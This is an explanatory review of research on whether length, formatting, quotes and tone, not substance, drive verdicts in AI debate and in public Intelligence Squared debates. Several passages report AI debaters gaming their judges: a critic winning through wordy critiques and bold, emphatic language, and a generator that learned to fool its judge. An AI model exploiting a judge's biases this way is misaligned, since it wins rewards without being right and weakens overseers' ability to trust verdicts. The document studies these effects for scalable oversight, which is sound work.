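# Measuring how much surface features explain debate verdicts

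## Style, substance and the judge of a debate

In AI debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker language model, and the judge's choice is the verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly. In that version, both systems see the question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

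Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the exchange ends, without considering every fact about the two places. This depends on their stated claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

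Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and has no opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) first tried both procedures with people in place of the AI systems. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could support their claims with short quotes that the debate software verified as word for word from the story. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge could ask questions. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared (78% for debate and 80% for consultancy).

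More recent results depend on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterward, while consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

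These figures count correct verdicts but don't show what produced them. A judge may follow the substance of a debate, meaning its claims, evidence and reasoning, but may also follow surface features, such as wordiness, formatting or tone, which could change while the substance stayed the same. This is a bigger problem in AI debate than in a debate between two people, because Irving and colleagues want developers to train AI systems on the verdicts, and a system rewarded for winning will learn to use whatever persuades the judge.

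Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model's judgments supply the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained one model both to solve mathematics problems as a generator and to argue as a critic that the solutions were wrong, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs with no word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward wordy text. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this. Under the limit, training with a critic kept the generator's accuracy near its peak, whereas a generator trained without one learned to fool the judge and became less accurate as training went on. The researchers still think that exploiting the judge, or judge hacking, is probably the default result of debate training unless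 someone restrains the players. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical devices also moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

### Three questions about one feature

Suppose that the longer speech usually wins. It is easy to hear three different complaints in that sentence:

- Length predicts the verdict. Someone who knew only the word counts could guess the winner better than chance.
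- Changing the length would change the verdict. The same case, padded out, would win debates that it now loses.
- Length makes verdicts less accurate. It pulls judges away from the right answer.

Answer length can predict a judge's verdicts even when adding words does not make an answer more likely to win. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language-model judges on two sets of paired answers. In one set of 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer. Each judge preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases, so length predicts the verdict almost perfectly on those pairs. In another set of 50 pairs, one answer was an expansion of the other to nearly three times its length, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter answer and GPT-4o showed almost no preference, so those two judges were rewarding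 completeness in the first set, not length. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the expanded answers, by 0.44 and 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1. The sets are small (Claude's lean comes to a net six verdicts out of 50), but the judges differ too much for any single statement about "length bias" to hold for all of them.

A feature can also change verdicts without changing overall accuracy. Suppose a judge picks the right side 75% of the time, and bold type adds ten percentage points to the chances of whichever side uses it. If the side with the right answer uses bold type in half of the debates and its opponent uses it in the other half, the judge is right 85% of the time in the first half and 65% in the second, so the average is still 75%. If only the side with the wrong answer uses bold type, and does so in every debate, accuracy falls to 65%. The effect on accuracy therefore depends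 on which side uses the feature as well as on how strongly judges react to it.

Some cues would even help the judge. Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often takes longer to write a speech, so they showed neither speech until both were ready. A judge who could see the delay might well have caught more liars, but the experiment was meant to test whether the arguments themselves reveal the truth.

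### Regression, rewriting and ablation

Researchers study these questions in three main ways. The first is regression, which relates the verdicts in a set of finished debates to measured features of the transcripts. It can show which features go with winning when the other measured features are equal, but it cannot rule out an unmeasured cause. The second is a content-preserving rewrite, which is meant to change one surface feature of a text without changing its substance. A new verdict on the rewritten text can show that the feature itself matters, but only if the substance stayed the same. The third is feature ablation, in which researchers remove one part of the transcript or hold it constant, then have a judge decide again. This can show that the verdict depends on that part, but not whether the judge was responding to its style or its substance. With any of these methods, researchers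 can draw conclusions about accuracy only if the debates have known right answers.

The regressions use log-odds. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a side that wins 75% of the time has odds of three to one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.1 in this case. An even contest has log-odds of 0, and a side that wins 25% of the time has log-odds of about −1.1. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds never pushes a probability past 0% or 100%, and it changes the probability most in close contests. An extra 0.5 takes a side from 50% to 62%, but from 90% only to 94%.

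Logistic regression expresses the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of features. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the judges' actual verdicts most probable. If the only feature is the difference in length, and its fitted weight is 0.5 per hundred words, a side that writes 200 words more than its opponent has log-odds of 1.0, or a 73% chance of winning. If the model also includes a second feature, for example the difference in verified quotes, the weight on length describes how the chances of winning differ between debates with the same difference in quotes but different differences in length.

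That weight may not show what a debater would gain by writing more, because it may be confounded. A confounder influences both the feature and the verdict, so the two can correlate even if the feature doesn't cause the verdict. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) discusses this problem in the context of whether complaining politely to a company brings a faster reply. Suppose a company receives 100 polite complaints and 100 rude ones. Of the polite complaints, 80 concern billing and 20 concern mortgages; of the rude ones, 20 concern billing and 80 concern mortgages. The company answers 90% of billing complaints and 40% of mortgage complaints within a week, regardless of politeness. Polite customers then get an answer within a week 80% of the time and rude customers 50% of the time, so politeness predicts a quick reply without causing it. The gap disappears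 when we compare polite and rude complaints on the same topic.

That repair works because topic is easy to record. In a debate, the likeliest confounder is the strength of the case: a debater with the facts on its side may find more to say and quote, and win because of the facts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collects attorneys' assessments of AI-written legal work, warns against judging the quality of a brief by whether its side won, since the law and the facts may have decided the case regardless of the brief. Characteristics of the speakers can also be confounders. *Estimating Causal Effects of Tone in Online Debates* (Sridhar and Getoor, 2019) points out that internet forum users' ideology and emotions shape both the tone of a reply and the responses that follow it. To isolate the effect of one attribute of a text, an analyst therefore needs a good description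 of the rest of the text, and *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) traces biased estimates to what such descriptions leave out.

Rewriting avoids much of this because the researcher, rather than the debater's circumstances, sets the feature. But it isolates the effect of style only if it changes style alone, and writing tools can alter what a text expresses. *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of the gap in writing scores between richer and poorer students, uses a language model to put essays into a common reference style. Because of this limitation, the paper interprets its style term as an association rather than a causal effect.

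### What counts as style

All three methods require someone to decide beforehand which features count as style, and people disagree about that. One view is that length, formatting and tone are noise that a good judge would ignore. Some of the evidence for this view is hard to rebut. Soumik showed judges 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. Two human readers preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five language-model judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. If the formatting had made the text that much easier to use, the human readers should have preferred it about as often as those models did.

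Style's share of wrong verdicts is less clear. Michael and colleagues tagged every debate that their human judges got wrong, allowing several tags per debate. They attributed 8% of these debates to a judge won over by rhetoric and style. In 46% the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. Style was therefore a minor cause of error with skilled human debaters and attentive human judges, but none of those debaters had trained for thousands of rounds against the same judge.

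The other view is that many so-called surface features are legitimate evidence. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that longer answers win because they carry more information. They had GPT-4 compare altered answers with its ordinary ones. Detailed answers beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones, but an answer pasted three times did worse than a single copy. This fits what Soumik found for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but not the results for the Llama and Gemini judges, which preferred expansions that should have earned a tie. Pasting a text three times is also a cruder trick than a capable debater would try. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang control for length and formatting when they rank chatbots, but they concede in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer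 and better.

The effect of length is hard to measure because evidence can be either a cause or a result of it. When a strong case gives a debater more to say, evidence is a confounder, and the analyst should control for it. When a generous word limit lets a debater fit in one more quote, the added evidence is part of the effect of length, and controlling for it hides a real benefit of longer speeches. Hedges are also hard to separate from substance. "The captain probably lied" makes a different claim from "the captain lied", though a regression might treat "probably" as only a softer tone. If the story leaves open whether the captain lied, the hedge is accurate, and a judge who gives it weight is responding to substance.

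In philosophy, Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice could reasonably choose between two rival experts whose arguments the novice cannot assess. He separates direct justification, where the listener has grounds to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion, from indirect justification, where the listener infers from how the experts argue which of them knows more. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, even for a listener who cannot check the rebuttals. Quick and smooth replies may be evidence too, but Goldman calls them "problematic indicators" because a well-coached witness can sound polished without having the knowledge. In a footnote, he adds Scott Brewer's point that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it.

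A fluent rebuttal from an untrained speaker may be evidence of what the speaker knows. But when a debater is trained to win and fluency earns reward, it can learn to be fluent whether or not its answer is right. Removing one cue may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) considers models that score answers during training and rely on several correlated features, each of which carries some signal about quality. It argues that correcting for one feature redirects the training pressure onto others. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic adopted bold type and emphatic language even under a 150-word limit. The limit also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in more depth, which might have helped the judge.

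## Predicting the winners of 118 public debates

Regression requires finished debates with recorded verdicts, and the live public debate series Intelligence Squared U.S. provides them. In each debate, two teams of experts argue for and against a motion, and the audience votes before and after. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) used transcripts of 118 of these debates in *Winning on the Merits* to study whether teams win because of the topics they argue from as well as the language they use.

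Each speaker has seven minutes to open and two to close, with a moderated discussion in between. A transcript is about 17,500 words long. Audience members record their opinion on the motion (for, against or undecided) before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. The side for the motion won 60 of the 118 debates, so always guessing "for" would be right 51% of the time.

### How the model combines topics and language

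Wang and colleagues assume that some topics help one side however it phrases them. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, the topic of innocent people being executed helps the abolitionists more than their opponents. This advantage isn't directly visible in the transcript, so the model gives each topic a hidden label, strong or weak, for each side.

The researchers use a topic model, which groups sentences by the words they share, to divide each debate into topics, about 14 on average. They treat consecutive sentences by one side on one topic as a single argument. For each argument, they count linguistic features, including pronouns, numbers, emotional words, hedges, questions and connectives. Some features describe the exchange between the sides, such as how many words a team uses to answer its opponents on the same topic.

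The model then combines these counts with the strong and weak topic labels. For example, if an argument contains "you" three times and its topic is strong for the speaker's side, the feature "you" is 3, "you in a strong topic" is 3 and "you in a weak topic" is 0. For each feature, the model adds up the values over all of each side's arguments, takes the difference between the two sides and multiplies it by a weight.

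In a new debate the weights are known but the labels are not, so the model computes two scores. One uses the labels that most favor the "for" side and the other uses the labels that most favor the "against" side. The side with the higher score is the predicted winner. Suppose there is one topic, each "we" in a strong topic is worth 0.3, each "you" in a weak topic is worth −0.2, and nothing else counts:

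| Side | Uses of "we" | Uses of "you" | Points if the topic is strong for it | Points if the topic is weak for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 10 | 2 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Against | 4 | 6 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

The "for" side scores highest when the topic is labeled strong for it and weak for the "against" side, which gives 3.0 − (−1.2) = 4.2. With the opposite labels, the "against" side scores 1.2 − (−0.4) = 1.6. Because 4.2 is higher, the model predicts that the "for" side wins.

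Training has to find both the weights and the labels, and each depends on the other. Wang and colleagues start by guessing that a topic is strong for whichever side uses it more. They then hold those labels fixed and fit weights that separate the debates the "for" side won from those it lost. To do this they use a support vector machine, which scores a weighted sum of features as logistic regression does, but is fitted to leave a wide gap between wins and losses instead of to estimate probabilities.

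Next they revise the labels in debates that the "for" side won, choosing those that give it the highest score under the current weights. In debates that it lost, they find the labels that would give it the highest score, then adjust the weights so that even this score is a losing one. They repeat the two steps until the weights settle. The result is a local optimum, meaning a solution that small changes cannot improve, and a different first guess may lead to a different one.

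### Nine more debates

To test the model, Wang and colleagues trained it on all the debates but one, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every debate. They compared it with an ordinary support vector machine that had the same features but no labels:

| Features included | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic counts (words, pronouns, emotion, applause) | 57.6% | 59.3% |
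| Adding style, meaning and connectives | 59.3% | 65.3% |
| Adding sentence and argument features | 62.7% | 69.5% |
| Adding interaction between the sides | 66.1% | 73.7% |

Applause and laughter alone reached at most 58.5% accuracy, and single words and word pairs at most 63.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the persuasive effect of content is crucial to the outcome. They describe the 66% as the accuracy of linguistic features alone, but those features include applause and laughter. Without audience reactions, the two figures are 65.3% and 72.0%, so the gap between them hardly changes.

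The "linguistic features" behind the 66% include numbers, names of people and places, and replies to an opponent's argument, so they capture some substance as well as style. A team that cites a 4.1% rate of wrongful capital convictions, for example, is offering evidence. The 66% therefore does not measure the contribution of style alone, and the remaining eight points do not measure the whole contribution of substance.

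The labels have the opposite problem, because in a new debate the model infers them from language. The small example above shows that they may add little. The gap between the two scores is 4.2 − 1.6 = 2.6. Adding the "for" side's two possible totals (3.0 and −0.4) and subtracting the "against" side's two (1.2 and −1.2) also gives 2.6, without deciding which labels are right. This holds for any number of topics, as long as each label affects only its own side's features. In the first three rows of the table, nothing ties one side's labels to the other's, so the published prediction rule reduces to an ordinary weighted sum of language counts. The gains in those rows, of up to seven points, must come from the different weights that training produced. The labels themselves can change a prediction only when the model includes features that depend on both sides' labels at once, or an optional rule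 that no topic may be strong for both sides.

The sample is also small. The difference between 66.1% and 73.7% is nine debates out of 118. Wang and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but 73.7% is the highest of eight results. They tried four ways of choosing the first labels, each with and without the optional rule, and the results ranged from 67.8% to 73.7%, with an average of 71%. The lowest result, from random first labels without the optional rule, was only two debates better than the machine with no labels. The researchers found no significant difference between the starting methods. The choice of method may therefore matter little, but the finding also means that 118 debates are too few to tell 68% from 74% with any confidence.

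### Whether winners had stronger topics

The model labeled 59.5% of winners' topics as strong, compared with 54.5% of losers'. A debate has about 14 topics, so the difference is less than one topic per debate. Wang and colleagues trained the model for this comparison on all 118 debates, so the outcomes had already influenced the labels. A model trained to tell winners from losers would tend to give winners more strong topics even if the labels had little to do with the quality of the arguments.

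Human ratings avoid that circularity. Three raters who did not know the outcomes read the arguments on 268 topics from 20 debates. They first judged whether each topic was coherent, then whether each coherent topic was strong for both sides, one side or neither. On average they rated 44.4% of winners' topics strong and 30.1% of losers'. This gap is nearly three times the model's and is the paper's best evidence that substance matters. But the raters often disagreed (their agreement was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they read each topic in the debaters' own words, so good phrasing may have influenced their ratings as well as the audience.

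Wang and colleagues also suggest that winners steer the debate toward favorable topics, since 61.4% of winners' changes of subject led to a topic that was strong for them, compared with 53.6% for losers. But these figures are close to the share of each side's topics that were strong, so a team picking at random from its own topics would have landed on a strong one about as often.

Even if the "strong" label were reliable, it would describe persuasiveness to this audience, and a misleading statistic can be very persuasive. The motions concern policy and society and have no verified correct answers, so the data cannot show whether style misled audiences or strong topics led them to the truth.

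### Answering the opponent

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), an earlier analysis of the same series, examined whether winners and losers respond to each other differently in 108 debates. It identified each side's talking points, the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents', and measured how much of the discussion each side spent on its own talking points and on the other side's. It also counted new words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other used at least twice. In a debate about whether millennials "stand a chance", one team called its generation "digital natives", and the other replied that people from the previous generation had founded the companies that made them digital natives.

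Winners took up more of the points that their opponents introduced. Annotators checked 50 such points and found that the other side had challenged 26 of them and supported only seven. They judged that 13 were not real shared points, since the two sides were using the same word for different ideas. A logistic regression on these measures of conversational flow correctly predicted the winner of 63% of debates, or 65% when the researchers used automatic selection to pick the most useful features. Predictions based on audience reactions were correct for 60%.

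The number of words and turns on each side predicted the winner no better than chance. This contrasts with the AI judges that reward padding, but the comparison is limited because opening and closing statements have fixed times and a moderator controls the discussion, so neither side can speak for three times as long as the other.

Wang and colleagues ran their model on nearly the same debates and reached 73%, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 65%. Wang and colleagues attribute wins to better topics, while Zhang and colleagues attribute them to closer engagement with the opponent. The higher accuracy does not settle which explanation is right, because Wang and colleagues' model also includes features for interaction between the sides, such as answering the opponent, and adding these raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 73.7%. A team with good answers to its opponents' points is also likely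 to take them up more often, so engagement may partly be a sign of a strong case.

### From prediction to cause

Better predictions would not show how a team could win. Wang and colleagues found that strong topics were associated with more uses of "we" and weak ones with more uses of "you", but a team that replaced "you" with "we" throughout its speeches might gain nothing.

The audience's starting opinions affect the verdict and may also affect how the teams speak. Counting votes gained does not fully remove this influence, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it separates the effect of the debate from the audience's prior leaning. Drutman's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2016) examined 119 debates and found that initially unpopular positions tended to gain support, especially on science and technology. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates from the series, found that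 when the "for" side began with at least 60% of the vote, it lost six times out of seven. In a debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the "for" side converted 44% of its opponents' supporters, lost only 26% of its own, and won over more of the undecided voters than its opponents did. It still lost, because it had started with 57% of the audience and had fewer people left to convert. If teams facing a hostile audience use more conciliatory language, a regression that omits the first vote will overstate how effective that language is.

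A transcript also omits how the speakers looked and sounded. Paxton and Dale (2014), in *Leveraging Linguistic Content and Debater Traits to Predict Debate Outcomes*, asked students to rate photographs of the speakers in 48 of the debates. When their members were rated more attractive, teams for the motion won more often and teams against it won less often. This result warrants caution because the reversal is odd and the analysis treats thousands of speaking turns as separate observations, although there were only 48 verdicts. Voice may matter too. Nott, Vadapalli and van der Haar (2025), in *Evaluating Debate Persuasiveness Through Audio Analysis and Regression Techniques*, tried to predict judges' scores from the sound of 72 recorded speeches and described their preliminary results as promising.

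Features of language also occur together. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which often comes with positive emotion. The "natural" effect of optimism includes part of the effect of that emotion, which the "isolated" effect leaves out. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* defines the isolated effect as an average over all the ways the rest of the text could vary. The weight on "we" in Wang and colleagues' model depends on which other features are in the model and how the fitting procedure divides weight among correlated features, so it is neither the natural nor the isolated effect.

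The accuracy gained by adding a feature depends on which features the model already has, so it doesn't measure the share of verdicts that the feature explains. If two features each predict 70% of verdicts and always point to the same winner, whichever is added first raises accuracy by 20 points over chance, and the other adds nothing. Measures of explained share have the same problem when features overlap. Wang and colleagues added topic strength to a model that already had the linguistic features. They did not report the gain in the opposite order, which could hardly be measured with strength labels inferred from language.

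### Language models as annotators

Newer work replaces some of the counting by having a language model read each argument. Asking the model directly for the winner is risky because speaking order can bias its answer. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) gave GPT-4 a sample of 52 Intelligence Squared debates in which the last side to speak had won exactly half, and GPT-4 still favored the side that spoke last.

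In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) asked language models for more limited judgments. Their main data come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Each test pair contains one successful and one unsuccessful reply from the same discussion, chosen to have similar vocabulary. This holds the question and the reader fixed, which is not possible with the public debates. Five language models analyzed every reply for six persuasion strategies, including justification, distraction and attacks on reputation, and scored it from 1 to 10 on each. A small neural network trained on these scores identified the successful reply in 61% to 65% of pairs, depending on the language model. Asking the same models for a single persuasiveness score identified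 it in 54% to 62%.

These scores mix measurements of strategy with the language model's own opinion of the reply, because the prompts asked how each strategy contributed to the reply's persuasiveness. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring 15 rhetorical dimensions with fixed word lists and rules. The same text always gets the same score, and a researcher can trace the score back to particular words. However, the rules cannot judge truth or logic. Their "evidence" dimension picks up features such as statistics and named sources, so a false statistic counts as much as a true one.

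In formal Chinese debates, ratings of argument quality predicted the winner better than counts of the strategies speakers used. According to the appendices to *Large Language Model-Empowered Debate Outcome Prediction via Argument Quality Assessment*, GPT-4.5 assigned every sentence a strategy, such as causal reasoning, analogy or rhetorical question. Counts of these strategies predicted the winner 50% to 59% of the time across four types of classifier, while quality ratings reached 63% to 66%. The ratings covered how well an argument supported the speaker's position, how well it responded to the opponent, and its linguistic style. Style ratings alone averaged 63.7% and support ratings alone 51.1%, compared with 64.8% for all three together. The best combination was style and response, at 66.0%.

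These figures appear to favor style over substance, contrary to Wang and colleagues' conclusion. The usefulness of the response ratings fits Zhang and colleagues' findings. But the confidence intervals for the full set of ratings are roughly nine to twelve points wide, and raters who find an argument convincing may also rate its style higher.

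## Changing the length and the quotes in AI debates

Researchers who study public debates can't control the speeches, and usually nobody knows which side was right. With AI debaters, they can control the length and content of the speeches and use questions with known answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, mainly with GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. These models are now several generations old, so the results on length and quotes are dated, but the methods still apply.

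Like Michael and colleagues, they used questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Over three rounds, one copy of a model defended the right answer and another defended the most plausible wrong one. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers often used best-of-16 sampling, in which the model wrote 16 versions of each argument and a language model prompted much like the judge picked the most convincing. With these debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the question and the two answers. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

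Debaters could quote from the story. The software checked whether each quote matched the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labeled it verified or unverified. The researchers told the language-model judges to trust only verified quotes. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

### A tournament of word counts

Khan and colleagues tried to improve the debaters by having a second model criticize each argument, which the debater then revised. Revised arguments won more often, but many were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge preferred long ones.

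To find out, they told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, which made six debaters. The debaters competed in a tournament over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The tournament used the Swiss system, as in chess, which needs fewer matches because it pairs debaters with similar records. Each pair debated the questions twice, swapping answers the second time, so that neither benefited from having the easier side.

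The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, strength scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings whose predicted win rates came closest to the actual ones. Debaters told to write more won more often, so the ratings rose with the word count.

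The researchers set the word counts, and the same model defended the same answers at every length, so the strength of the case cannot be a confounder. The instruction to write more must have changed the verdicts. But a 300-word argument has room for more quotes and more reasoning than a 100-word one. Khan and colleagues describe the judge as favoring longer arguments even when they are of lower quality, but the ratings alone cannot show this because they do not measure quality separately. The ratings also do not show whether length made the judge less accurate, because each debater defended right and wrong answers equally often.

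Soumik's expanded answers come closer to isolating the effect of length because they were designed to add no new facts. The Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash judges all preferred them, so GPT-4-Turbo is not the only judge that prefers longer answers.

### Limiting length before the debate

Khan and colleagues controlled length by asking debaters for 100 words and rejecting any argument under 70 or over 150. The range had to be fairly wide because models often miss a requested word count. Claude sometimes wrote 70 words too many, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed closer to the target. To have enough left after rejections, the researchers generated three times as many arguments as they needed, so a best-of-16 debater wrote 48 versions of each speech. If too few met the limits, the software shortened some of the long ones.

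With a regression, the analyst would instead let debaters write as much as they liked and adjust for length afterward. The adjustment depends on the model's assumptions. A single weight for length, for example, assumes that going from 100 to 200 words raises the log-odds of winning as much as going from 200 to 300. The analyst also needs enough debates in which the side with less evidence wrote more. If the side with more evidence always writes more, the analyst cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of evidence. A word limit avoids these problems because when both sides write about the same amount, length cannot favor either of them, however strongly the judge would have reacted to it.

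The limit still allows some variation in length. If each extra hundred words adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, the largest difference it allows, 150 words against 70, gives the longer side a 60% chance against an equally good opponent. Most differences will be smaller, but arguments revised after criticism still tended to be longer than unrevised ones. A researcher comparing the two could therefore use a limit to keep the differences small and a regression to adjust for what remains.

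When a limit makes all the arguments nearly the same length, the debates provide little information about how much length affects the verdicts. The results also apply only to arguments of about that length.

Speaking order needs a different solution, because one side has to come first. Khan and colleagues had the language-model judges read every debate twice, with the sides in opposite positions. A judge may still favor one position, but both sides benefit from it equally. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference in accuracy between this method and assigning positions at random, which takes half as many verdicts.

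Length can also distort the comparison between debate and consultancy. If every speaker has the same limit, two debaters provide twice as much text as one consultant, and judges may be more accurate with debate only because they have more to read. Khan and colleagues gave consultants 300 words per argument and debaters 150, so that either kind of transcript could contain 900 words. Human judges were still more accurate with debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues asked both consultants and debaters to stay within 150 words per turn, so the extra text may explain part of the advantage they found for debate over consultancy.

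### Length and human judges

GPT-4-Turbo's preference for longer arguments may not extend to people. Khan and colleagues had human judges read debates by two weaker debaters whose Elo ratings, based on language-model judges, were 139 points apart. With that gap, the higher-rated debater should have beaten the other 69% of the time, but the two had very similar results with human judges. The researchers concluded that people and language models probably differ in what persuades them.

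Khan and colleagues also tested argument length with human judges. In one condition each argument had 80 to 110 words, and in the other 300 to 350. The trial covered 32 questions and produced 578 verdicts on debates and consultancies. They drew no conclusion about length from it. In this trial and every other experiment where people read finished transcripts, human accuracy in debates between GPT-4 models was between 86% and 92%. That range is narrow given that the experiments also differed in questions, prompts and debater models.

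But in the tournament, long arguments competed against short ones, while in the human trial, both sides of a debate wrote at the same length. The trial could therefore show whether people judge long debates more accurately than short ones, but not whether they favor the side that writes more.

Sixteen of the 21 judges answered a survey shortly before the trial. Of those, 56% found debates with longer arguments easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference.

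Later experiments with language-model judges suggest that the best length depends on the judge. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one copy of a small language model explain the right answer to a question in neutral terms. A second copy defended a false answer with emotional language and complete confidence, and a third picked the winner. Both sides had the same word limit, which the researchers varied from 30 to 300 words. They counted wrong verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones. For most of the five models they tested, this measure was lowest at limits of about 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, it rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed low for Phi-4 14B.

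Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers lack the detail a judge needs, while long ones leave more room for emotional appeals. Their experiment cannot confirm this because they asked the side with the right answer to be concise and the other side to be forceful, so the forceful side may have written more when the length limit was high. A shared maximum makes speeches equally long only if both sides use all of it, which is why Khan and colleagues also set a minimum.

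*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) suggests that length can also make an argument harder to assess, even if the judge has no preference for long arguments. Language models ranked all the arguments in an online debate, and the researchers compared their rankings with those of a formal method that scores each argument by the arguments supporting and attacking it. With simple instructions, the models did best on the shortest arguments and worse on longer ones, with a slight recovery for the longest.

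### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues studied quotes by feature ablation, using three versions of the same task. Debaters could only quote from the story in one version, only argue in their own words in another, and do both in the third. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, and the researchers repeated the test with consultancy.

The judge was most accurate with quotes only and least accurate with arguments only, in both debate and consultancy. Adding free prose to the quotes helped the side with the wrong answer, so accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues still allowed both quotes and prose in their main experiments, because people find such debates more natural to read.

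A likely reason is that the story contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one. A debater who can only quote may leave out inconvenient lines but cannot change the wording of the rest. A debater who can also write prose can put the quoted lines in a misleading context. If there are no quotes at all, the debater can invent a different plot, and the judge has no way to find out.

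However, removing the prose also removes substance, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of style alone. A false statement about the plot misleads by its content, even when it is plainly worded. The three versions may also differ in how much of the story the judge sees, since a debater that cannot argue may fill its speeches with quotes.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues take the ablation as a sign that verifying quotes contributes more to accuracy in this task than argument does. They add that a tool for checking quotes may be unrealistic when AI systems know far more than the people who supervise them. In their own experiments, debate made most judges more accurate on questions about an article that only the debaters could read, though judges who could read the article themselves did better still. On questions with no such article, judges weaker than the debaters did little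 or no better with a debate than alone. The two kinds of question also differ in other ways, including how much the judge already knows, but the results fit the idea that these debates help mainly by giving the judge information.

Judges can see more quoted text and still be less accurate. Michael and colleagues limited each debater to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotes, and doubled both limits for consultants. Human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, and the two debaters together quoted 362, but judges were more accurate in the debates. Michael and colleagues think consultants quote more because judges give little weight to claims that no opponent can challenge. A dishonest consultant can also quote at length and leave out the passage that would settle the question.

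### When the right answer lost

Khan and colleagues also examined their human judges' mistakes. In the main experiment, 161 of 953 verdicts were wrong, with error rates of 12% for debates and 22% for consultancies. For each mistake, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then labeled one or more causes.

In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly. Often the story contained a line that clearly supported this side or refuted its opponent, and the debater never used it. Some debaters repeated old quotes instead of finding new ones. The next most common causes were far behind:

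- The side with the right answer did not respond adequately to its opponent (26%).
- Quotes could not easily demonstrate the right answer (26%).
- The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence (25%).

In the consultancies, the main cause was that the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer (74%).

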